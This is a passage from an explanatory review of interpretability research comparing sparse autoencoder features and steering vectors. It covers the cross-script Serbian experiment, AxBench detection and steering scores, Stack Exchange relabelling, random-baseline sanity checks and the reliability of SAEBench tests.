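Translation changes wording more than paraphrase does. The earlier test of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on Wikipedia sentences in several languages is encouraging, but translations of the same sentence share a name and a topic, and never match exactly in meaning. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, avoids the mismatch in meaning by using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other keeps its meaning but gives a language model completely different tokens.

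Karne wrote 30 sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence) and ran them through five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Karne recorded which SAE features were active on each sentence's last token, then measured the overlap between sentences with Jaccard similarity, the number of features active on both sentences divided by the number active on at least one. The last column shows how many features two sentences would share at that similarity if each had 100 active features.

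| Sentences compared | Jaccard similarity | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.58 | 73 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.54 | 70 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.47 | 64 |
| Unrelated, different script | 0.28 | 44 |
| Unrelated, Serbian and English | 0.19 | 32 |

Many of the features don't depend on particular tokens, and this independence increases with model size. The similarity between versions of the same sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the similarity between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

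A feature that responds to the same Serbian sentence in both scripts may still follow wording rather than meaning, because the model may recognise the same words in either script. The third row is the most relevant test because both the words and the letters change, and the overlap is still well above the 44 for unrelated sentences. Karne also argues that such pairs rarely occur together in training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the overlap.

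But features for topics such as weather or cooking would produce the same pattern without representing what a sentence asserts, because a paraphrase keeps the topic and an unrelated sentence doesn't. A hard negative would help, such as pairing "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog", which has the same words but a different meaning. The experiment also compares whole sets of features, so it supports the view that SAEs contain many features above the level of tokens but doesn't validate any individual feature or its label.

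### Encoding passages instead of tokens

If SAEs favour wording partly because they have to rebuild the activation of every token, training them on longer stretches of text might help. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), using a Qwen model with nine billion parameters. Their Mean-Chunk SAE averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to rebuild the average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE takes the same kind of average but learns to predict the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. The neighbouring passage probably uses different words, so its subject should be easier to predict than its wording. For comparison, they trained two single-token SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, on the same texts with the same number of features.

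They then drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages from different documents that strongly activated the feature. The model was not told which SAE the feature came from. A feature counted as semantic if one concept explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the feature. By this standard, 17.2% of BatchTopK's features were semantic, 16.8% of Temporal's and 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's. The sampling error is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain why Mean-Chunk's share is about twice the others'.

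The census would detect the invented feature for "sorry" from the apology example, because one word accounts for all its top passages. It could miss a feature that responds to any word on a list such as "sorry", "apologies" and "forgive", since the instructions allow related words to accompany a concept. The judge was also given only passages that activate the feature, with no hard negatives. Without the activation values, it could not identify which token had activated a token-level feature, which may have made those features harder to recognise.

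A retrieval test separates meaning from wording more fully. It uses an SAE's features for one passage to find another passage from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two share at most a tenth of their words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. Even features trained on single tokens therefore carry a lot of information that doesn't depend on shared words. Cross-Chunk has an advantage because it was trained to predict one passage of a document from another.

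Wang and colleagues also study reasoning, but divide it into five narrower relations, such as planning, causal explanation and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after an obstacle). A passage can express backtracking without the cue "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but involves no backtracking. For each SAE and relation, they chose one feature and fixed its cut-off before testing it on two sets of rewritten passages. One set kept the relation but removed the cues, and the other kept the cues but removed the relation.

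Mean-Chunk's feature recognised 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while the features of both token-level SAEs recognised under 5%. This is the best evidence so far of a single feature that follows a kind of reasoning when the usual words are missing. The results are more modest on a combined score, which averages the share of cue-free passages recognised and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A feature that never fires would score 50%, because it rejects every cue-only passage. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, Temporal scored 25.9%, and three SAEs trained on both chunk tasks at once scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

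The test is also harder for the token-level SAEs to pass than for the others, because the rewriting model had to put the trigger words of the BatchTopK and Temporal features into the cue-only passages and keep such words out of the cue-free ones. It did not do the same for the triggers of the chunk-level features, which are unknown. Ma and colleagues tested every feature using its own top tokens, but no one has yet run a similar search on Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature.

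The two studies also use different definitions of reasoning. Wang and colleagues include planning, which they define as organising actions towards a goal. In Ma and colleagues' study, one of Gemini's successful counterexamples, a text supposedly free of reasoning, explains that tourists who want to reach a ruined temple must first cross the jungle and then take the old bridge over a river. That text contains planning under Wang and colleagues' broader definition, so the feature fired on it correctly.

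## Comparing both methods on the same concepts

Most of the experiments described so far test either steering vectors or SAE features, and each uses its own concepts. Finding out which kind of direction matches a concept better requires testing both on the same concepts and texts. Wu and colleagues built AxBench for this in 2025, when no benchmark allowed direct comparisons between methods for reading and steering a model.

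### From a label to a test

AxBench starts from a list of short concept descriptions, which Wu and colleagues took from the labels of Gemma Scope features. They took 500 for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. About 70% of the concepts concern ordinary text, and the rest are split equally between mathematics and code.

For each concept, a language model writes texts that contain it and texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept are hard negatives. To write these, the model finds words that are associated with the concept but also have an unrelated meaning, and uses them with that meaning. As an invented example, if the concept is "paper money", a text about a twenty-dollar bill contains it, and a text about a duck cleaning its bill is a hard negative.

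Each concept on the list comes from the label of an SAE feature, and AxBench tests that feature on the concept. This helps the SAE, because the list leaves out any concept that has no labeled feature. But it hurts the SAE when a label is wrong. If a feature that only detects the word "sorry" is labeled "apology", AxBench tests it on apologies. DiffMean avoids this error because it builds a new direction from texts that fit the description.

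### Detection and the bag of words

A text's detection score is the highest score among its tokens. The researchers summarise these scores with the AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. If three texts with the concept score 9, 7 and 4, and three without it score 6, 2 and 1, only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (4 and 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

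Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which comes from the group behind AxBench, lists these averages over the four settings:

| Method | How it detects a concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Difference in means between labelled texts | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Classifier trained on the activations | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 |
| Prompting | Asks a language model whether the text contains the concept | 0.929 |
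| SAE, reselected | Feature that best separates the labelled training texts | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Counts the words in the text | 0.914 |
| SAE, by label | Feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The bag-of-words classifier learns from the labelled texts which words are typical of the concept. It uses no activations and ignores word order, yet it ranks about 91 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 94 for DiffMean. At layer 31 of the larger model, the scores are almost equal, at 0.912 for the bag of words and 0.921 for DiffMean.

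DiffMean may do more than count words, but a method can get close to the top of this table just by counting them, so a high position is poor evidence of anything deeper. A direction for meaning and a direction for typical vocabulary could both score above 0.9.

The hard negatives were supposed to prevent this, but they may be too easy. A text about a duck shares the word "bill" with texts about money, but it probably also contains "feathers" and "pond", which show that it isn't about money. A harder test would keep nearly all the words and change the meaning, as in "I'm sorry I broke it" and "I'm not sorry I broke it".

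A single AUROC can also hide failures on hard negatives, because it averages the AUROCs against ordinary and hard negatives, weighted by how many there are of each. If one negative in six were hard, a detector that was perfect on the ordinary ones and at chance on the hard ones would score 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.917. Reporting the two AUROCs separately would give much better evidence of whether the detector tracks meaning.

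The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. When they ignored the features' labels and picked the feature that best separated the training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to DiffMean. The abstract's claim that SAEs "are not competitive" on detection therefore fits the reselected features much less well than those chosen by label. The SAEs usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but the researchers did not find it by its label. However, reselection uses the same labelled texts as DiffMean, so the SAE loses the advantage of working without them.

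A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable when the concept is rare. Suppose that, at some cut-off, it flags 90% of the texts with the concept and 10% of the texts without it. Among 100 texts with the concept and 10,000 without it, the detector flags 90 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged texts contain the concept. For this reason, Wu and colleagues provide a separate test with 100 texts without the concept for every text with it.

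In another large comparison, described by Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and another on the values of SAE features. The SAE classifier did no better, even when labels were noisy or one answer was rare. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation. Despite that loss, a few well-chosen features could have been easier to learn from when examples were scarce, but the SAE classifier did no better in that case either.

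### Steering

To test steering, Wu and colleagues give the model ten everyday instructions per concept and steer it while it answers. The three ratings described earlier, for concept, instruction and fluency, combine into

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the score 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same ratings, give examples of both. When they steered Gemma-2-9B towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model gave the right translation and added advice about drinking responsibly. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. When they steered it towards China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide got 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall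 score was 0.

Stanford NLP gives these average scores:

| Model and layer | Prompting | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | SAE, by label | SAE, reselected | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.095 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.132 | 0.091 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.099 |
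| Average | 0.894 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.098 |

These numbers are average scores on the scale from 0 to 2. The leaderboard's heading labels them win rates, but a win rate can't exceed 1.

Prompting here means asking the model in words to include the concept. It easily outperforms the other methods, and it is the only one in the table that does clearly better in the larger model. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since developers train chat models to follow instructions such as "mention baseball".

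The averages for DiffMean and SAE features are so low that most answers must have scored zero. Because the ratings are whole numbers, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAE average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the answers scored above zero. The limit for DiffMean is 23.9%. With prompting, at least 44.7% of the answers must have scored above zero. DiffMean beats the SAE features in all four settings, but its lead is much larger in the earlier layer of each model (0.120 and 0.131) than in the later layer (0.027 and 0.018).

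Better detection did not lead to better steering. Reselecting the SAE feature raised the AUROC by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe nearly matched DiffMean in detection but came last in steering. These results fit Sadeghi and Becker's earlier finding that the best detector of truthfulness or sentiment was not the best steering direction, and extend it to hundreds of concepts.

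### ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks

ReFT-r1, which is short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It learns one vector w per concept while the language model's weights stay fixed. During training, the model reads an instruction and a response that contains the concept. Each token i has an activation hᵢ and gets the detection score

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

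The method averages the k highest scores in the text and uses the result, m, as the steering strength for every token:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m w

The language model then predicts the response from the changed activations, and training adjusts w to minimise

loss = −log(probability of the response) + λ × (sum of the aᵢ outside the top k)

Suppose k is 2 and the four tokens of a short text score 6, 4, 1 and 0. Then m is 5, so every activation moves by 5w, and the penalty is λ × 1.

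The first part of the loss rewards a vector w that makes texts with the concept more likely when added. But the amount added is large only if w also scores highly on some tokens of those texts, so w has to detect the concept as well as cause it. The penalty keeps the scores on other tokens low. The researchers call the method weakly supervised because the labels mark which texts contain the concept, but not which tokens.

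DiffMean and ReFT-r1 have almost the same AUROC, at 0.942 and 0.938, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than twice as high. Both methods produce one vector from labelled texts, but DiffMean ignores what happens when a researcher adds the vector, which probably explains most of the difference in steering. At least by this measure, a single direction can steer far better than the low scores of DiffMean and SAE features suggest.

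Like the trained vectors discussed earlier, ReFT-r1 may learn words and phrases that recur in the example responses. Training it on responses in one style and testing it on the same concept in another style would show how much of its advantage depends on wording.

### Later entries on the leaderboard

The steering leaderboard now includes newer methods. HyperSteer, the network that produces vectors from written instructions, ranks above prompting, but Stanford NLP lists it in only two of the four settings. In those two, HyperSteer averages 0.917 and prompting averages 0.903. RePS, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, averages 0.720 over all four.

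SAE features have also reached higher steering scores. In the two settings for the larger model, the features that Arad and colleagues filtered by output score average 0.508, close to ReFT-r1's 0.516. Their filter, however, drops the concepts whose features fail it. Gerlach's *Results* (2026) reports 0.351 at layer 31 of the larger model for a method that combines several SAE features per concept, compared with 0.158 for DiffMean and 0.401 for ReFT-r1. DiffMean's lead in steering was thus over SAEs used in one way, with a single feature chosen by its label.

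### Relabelling features with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026 with a different way to label features. Their labels come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. A post about Major League Baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". Jørgensen and Hansen used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag.

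For each feature and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active. If the share exceeded a cut-off, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They tried cut-offs from 5% to 95% and kept the one with the best match according to

F = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature found, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of other posts it flagged. With c = 1, the formula gives the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set c so that the score is what it would be if only one post in a thousand had the tag. For a tag that actually appears on 1% of posts, c is about 10.

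The following invented case has 10,000 posts, of which 100 have the tag.

| Feature | Tagged posts found | Tagged posts missed | Other posts flagged | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Eager | 95 | 5 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The calibrated score ranks the cautious feature much higher. Jørgensen and Hansen wanted this because people leave out tags more often than they add wrong ones. For example, someone asking about PhD applications may mention Europe without tagging it. With a strict score, the best cut-off is high, so a passing mention doesn't count. In a later run, the ordinary F1 score also seemed to work, so the calibration may matter less than they first thought.

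They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they steered the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B on 20 instructions.

With tags from several of the forums, SAE features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning came second to prompting in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall than the features, but the features scored nearly as high on the concept rating alone.

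### What made the difference

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Labels written by language models | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Features | The one behind each label | The 50 best matches |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Active features per token | More | About 10 or 11 |
| Steering | Adds the direction | Clamps the feature |
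| Instructions for choosing the strength | 5 | 15 |

Wu and colleagues report in AxBench that they chose the steering strength separately for each concept, using half of its ten instructions to choose the strength and the other half to compute the score. This contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen, who list as another difference between the studies that AxBench used a single strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each pair of feature and tag in much the same way, but repeatedly divided 20 instructions into 15 for the choice and 5 for the score. Their choice is more reliable because it rests on more answers.

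Clamping and strength selection probably explain little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their published labels, and the results were largely consistent with the low scores in AxBench. They seem to have steered these features in the same way as the others, though they don't say so explicitly. If they did, the new procedure does not help without new features or labels.

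Sparsity doesn't seem to explain it either. Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found the closest link between interpretability and steering among the sparsest, so the less sparse SAEs in AxBench might have been at a disadvantage. But Jørgensen and Hansen found similar steering performance in SAEs of high and low sparsity. Removing the output-score filter also made only a modest difference.

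That leaves the concepts, the labels and the choice of features. One of their comparisons isolates the choice of features by using the old labels for both random features and the features their method had selected. The selected features steered better. Some features are easier to steer with regardless of their labels, and matching features to tags tends to find them.

The concepts also became easier, since scores for prompting, which doesn't use an SAE, rose too when the model received tags instead of the published labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the features narrowed the gap with prompting in the concept rating. Their argument is reasonable, but a tag like "baseball" may suit SAE features especially well. It names a subject that many texts discuss at length, and an SAE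 reduces its reconstruction loss more by learning a common subject than a rare one.

Easier concepts make the comparison with LoRA unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used the old labels, and did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. If prompting improved with the new concepts, LoRA and DiffMean might have improved too. They could have computed DiffMean from the same tagged posts. Their result shows that SAE features can steer much better than the AxBench average suggests, but the ranking of the methods on these concepts is still unknown.

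Selection also limits what the result can show about SAEs. The SAEs in the main experiment had about 131,000 features, so 50 pairs can involve at most 0.04% of them. A high average over these pairs shows that some features match concepts people use. It doesn't show how likely the SAE is to have a feature for a particular concept, which someone who wants to steer towards that concept needs to know. If a forum had 500 eligible tags and the 50 best pairs covered 40 of them, the average would leave out the other 460. A fairer test would fix the list of tags in advance, find the best feature for each, and include the failures in the average.

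Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings by hand on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so their results on layer 17 and on the other four forums are better protected against overfitting. They report mostly similar effects across forums. But all the good results come from one language model. When they tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different collection of SAEs, they could not steer it well.

They also go too far in arguing that successful steering, as a causal experiment, can confirm a label as the "ground truth" about a feature. When they steered with a feature labelled "poster" and asked for a review of a symphony concert, the model praised the orchestra's "vibrant posters" and a line-up of "orchestral posters". Each rating was 1, so the answer scored 1.0, about six times the AxBench average for SAE features. But "poster" mostly stood in for "performance" or "piece", and a feature that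 only promotes the word could have produced the answer. The ratings can also be too harsh. A feature for ornithology made the model describe Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches, and the judge gave 0 for the concept.

### Finding concepts that nobody asked for

Peng and colleagues interpret the poor results of SAEs differently. In AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the researcher names a concept and the method has to act on it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters.

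Movva and colleagues (2025) searched for what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted the number of clicks and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, direct prompting of a language model, or the same procedure without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

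A difference in means would do little to explain why some headlines are popular. Subtracting the average for unpopular headlines from the average for popular ones gives a single direction that mixes every reason for popularity, with none of them labelled. An SAE gives a long list of candidate features, each of which a person can read and test.

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. When the model had finished the first line, which ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, although that word would only appear at the end of the second line. They intervened on the features and confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme.

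A feature can also be less accurate when it is used for discovery than for detection. A feature for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest the hypothesis that surprise affects clicks. Researchers can then have people or a language model mark all the surprising headlines and test the hypothesis on those marks. This test helps researchers reject a false hypothesis, but it won't reveal a true one they missed because no feature corresponds to the concept that drives clicks or because the feature's label is misleading.

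Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may care more about acting on known concepts, and that SAEs may yet do well at that too. Arad and colleagues' results already suggest that they can. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is therefore more useful for identifying where SAEs have a clear advantage than for explaining every success and failure.

AxBench does not test this advantage, because it gives every method the concept in advance. Wu and colleagues also released large collections of DiffMean and ReFT-r1 vectors, which people can search much like an SAE. According to their code page, generating the training data costs less than a cent per concept. But such a collection can only contain concepts that someone has already listed, and AxBench's list came from the labels of SAE features.

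## Random baselines and the reliability of the scores

AxBench ranks methods against one another, and a simple method based on word counts ranked near the top on detection. Scores should also be compared with those of directions not fitted to the concept, because part of any score can come from the test itself.

Suppose a researcher searches 73,728 features for one that detects apologies, using 50 texts with an apology and 50 without. If every feature fired at random, a typical feature would sort about 50 of the 100 texts correctly, but the best one would probably sort about 71 correctly. On 100 new texts, that best feature would sort only about 50 correctly.

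Testing on new texts removes this luck, but the best of many random directions can still partly align with the direction for a concept. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction for apology, while the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. If apologies change the activations strongly enough, that best direction will detect some of them in new texts too. The fair baseline is therefore the score of a random direction chosen by the same search, which may be well above guessing.

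### Three SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such baselines for SAEs. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and three further kinds in which training can't freely change one part:

- The Frozen Decoder has random feature directions that never change. Its encoder learns when each feature should fire.
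- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions, which can move only as long as their cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights that never change, so chance determines which texts each feature responds to. It learns only the firing threshold and the decoder directions.

The researchers expected fully trained SAEs to score well above the random baselines if the usual tests measure what training has learned. For sparse probing, they pick the feature whose average value differs most between texts with and without a concept, and train a classifier on that feature alone. For causal editing, they use RAVEL, a test that replaces some feature values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes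 the intended change (cause) and how well it preserves other facts (isolation).

These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features per token.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
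| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). Each baseline score comes from the best baseline for that test, and no single baseline comes this close on all three. Over three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The baselines therefore don't fully match trained SAEs, but they come much closer than one would hope. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, so the trained SAE gains 0.22 over guessing, and the Frozen Encoder, whose response patterns are untrained, gains 0.14, more than half as much.

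The causal editing scores need their own baseline. An edit that changes nothing fails completely on cause but succeeds completely on isolation, so it should score about 0.5. One Frozen Decoder on Llama-3-8B failed altogether, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on sparse probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. A small gap between the trained and frozen SAEs on that layer mainly shows that the edits hardly worked with any SAE.

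### How random the baselines are

The Frozen Decoder still has a trained encoder. Interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so its good scores on these tests don't show that random detectors are as good as trained ones. The Frozen Encoder is the better baseline for them, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas trained features averaged 0.90.

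The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every concept direction is almost at right angles to r, so training can turn u towards the concept and give d a cosine of about 0.6 with it. That is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions.

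Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of these features can match a given concept direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this does not rule out a cosine of 0.6. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a concept. Under that limit, the sparse probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

They chose the limit of 0.8 because most decoder directions in one of their SAEs were still near their starting points after 10% of training, when the SAE already explained 82% of the variance. But directions can move much further by the end of training. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.231 between the final directions and their starting points in a freely trained SAE. In its ablation test, which removes features and measures the effect on the model,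 the trained SAE scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.2 times as high as a soft-frozen one. The apparent benefit of training therefore depends heavily on how much the baseline can learn.

### Recovering known features

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and looked for the feature closest to each true direction.

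When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a matching feature (cosine similarity above 0.8). JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also matched almost none of the directions, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations well without having a feature for a rare concept.

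The artificial data may exaggerate the problem for language models. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1, five times as large as in Gemma-2-2B, so they interfere more. But the directions were active independently, which should make them easier to tell apart than related concepts in real text. On a separate artificial benchmark with related features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

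TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was specific to the artificial data. But they also argue that the tests on real activations can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, in which case those tests can't show that TopK failed to find them.

### Weak SAEs or easy tests

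*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in its first abstract, from February 2026, that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Its revised abstract says instead that the tests are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The revised claim fits the evidence better, because a trained SAE and a partly random one may differ even when they get the same score on a test.

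Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on how a model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Steering the completions through a few SAE features worked markedly worse with a frozen decoder than with a trained one.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) describes a check that is easy to add to a labelling test. A language model names each feature, and the researchers score the feature on passages written for a different feature's name. Random directions and single neurons still had an accuracy of 36% to 66% on these mismatched passages because they are active on almost any text, while SAE features had 2% to 4%. A random direction can therefore appear to fit its own label because it is active on almost any text, and subtracting the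 mismatched score would reveal this.

Comparing features with human labels also helps. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models. They searched for small groups of features that fire on the images people had labeled with an attribute, then subtracted the score from the same search on an untrained SAE. Without that subtraction, larger SAEs score higher just because the search has more features to choose from. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and tested whether going from plain to striped switched on the features matched to "striped" and switched off those matched to "plain". Of the metrics they tried, only the corrected search score and this paired-image test reliably separated trained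 SAEs from untrained ones. Their baseline was easier to beat than a soft-frozen SAE, and nobody has yet shown that the result carries over to language.

Changing one attribute at a time also excludes most of the cues that usually accompany it. Larger SAEs tended to match the attributes better across ordinary images but respond less reliably to the controlled changes, which suggests that some of the better matches relied on those cues.

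### Random language models

Researchers can also train the SAE normally but randomise the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic labelling gave these SAEs' features scores similar to those of features from trained models. The paper's later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this claim to "many settings".

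A transformer with random weights can't have learned what an apology is, but its activations still depend on the tokens it receives. One of its features could therefore fire on "sorry", and that feature would score well on a labelling test. This baseline is useful for matching concepts because it shows how high a feature can score from the input words alone.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds high labelling scores for a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. Checking whether features reappear could therefore show that some features with high labelling scores are unreliable.

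Random SAEs can also help researchers interpret a positive result. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), researchers used SAE features to detect whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The result was 15.9 standard deviations from chance with the trained encoder and 16.4 with random directions in its place, so they stopped calling it an SAE signature. They tried only one set of random directions, but one success is enough to show that the detection doesn't need a trained SAE.

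### Tests that disagree with themselves

A test also needs to give the same answer twice. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench. Chanin ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be to show a reliable difference:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

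Here s is the standard deviation over the five runs, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence with so few runs.

| Test | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
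| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With the smaller version of sparse probing, a gap of 0.03, such as 0.72 versus 0.69, would be too small to trust from one run of each SAE. Korznikov and colleagues used that version but averaged over three seeds, which makes their comparison somewhat more reliable.

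The last two tests have worse problems than noise. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased examples, such as a set where all the doctors are male, then remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. This is close to separating a concept from a surface cue, so a reliable version of this test would be very useful. For targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features most important for recognising one profession, then check whether this harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for other professions.

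When researchers removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would mean that training made it worse. Chanin also ran the tests on artificial activations with known features and included a perfect SAE that returns exactly the right values. Spurious correlation removal with 10 features ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, the test's scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with true quality. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

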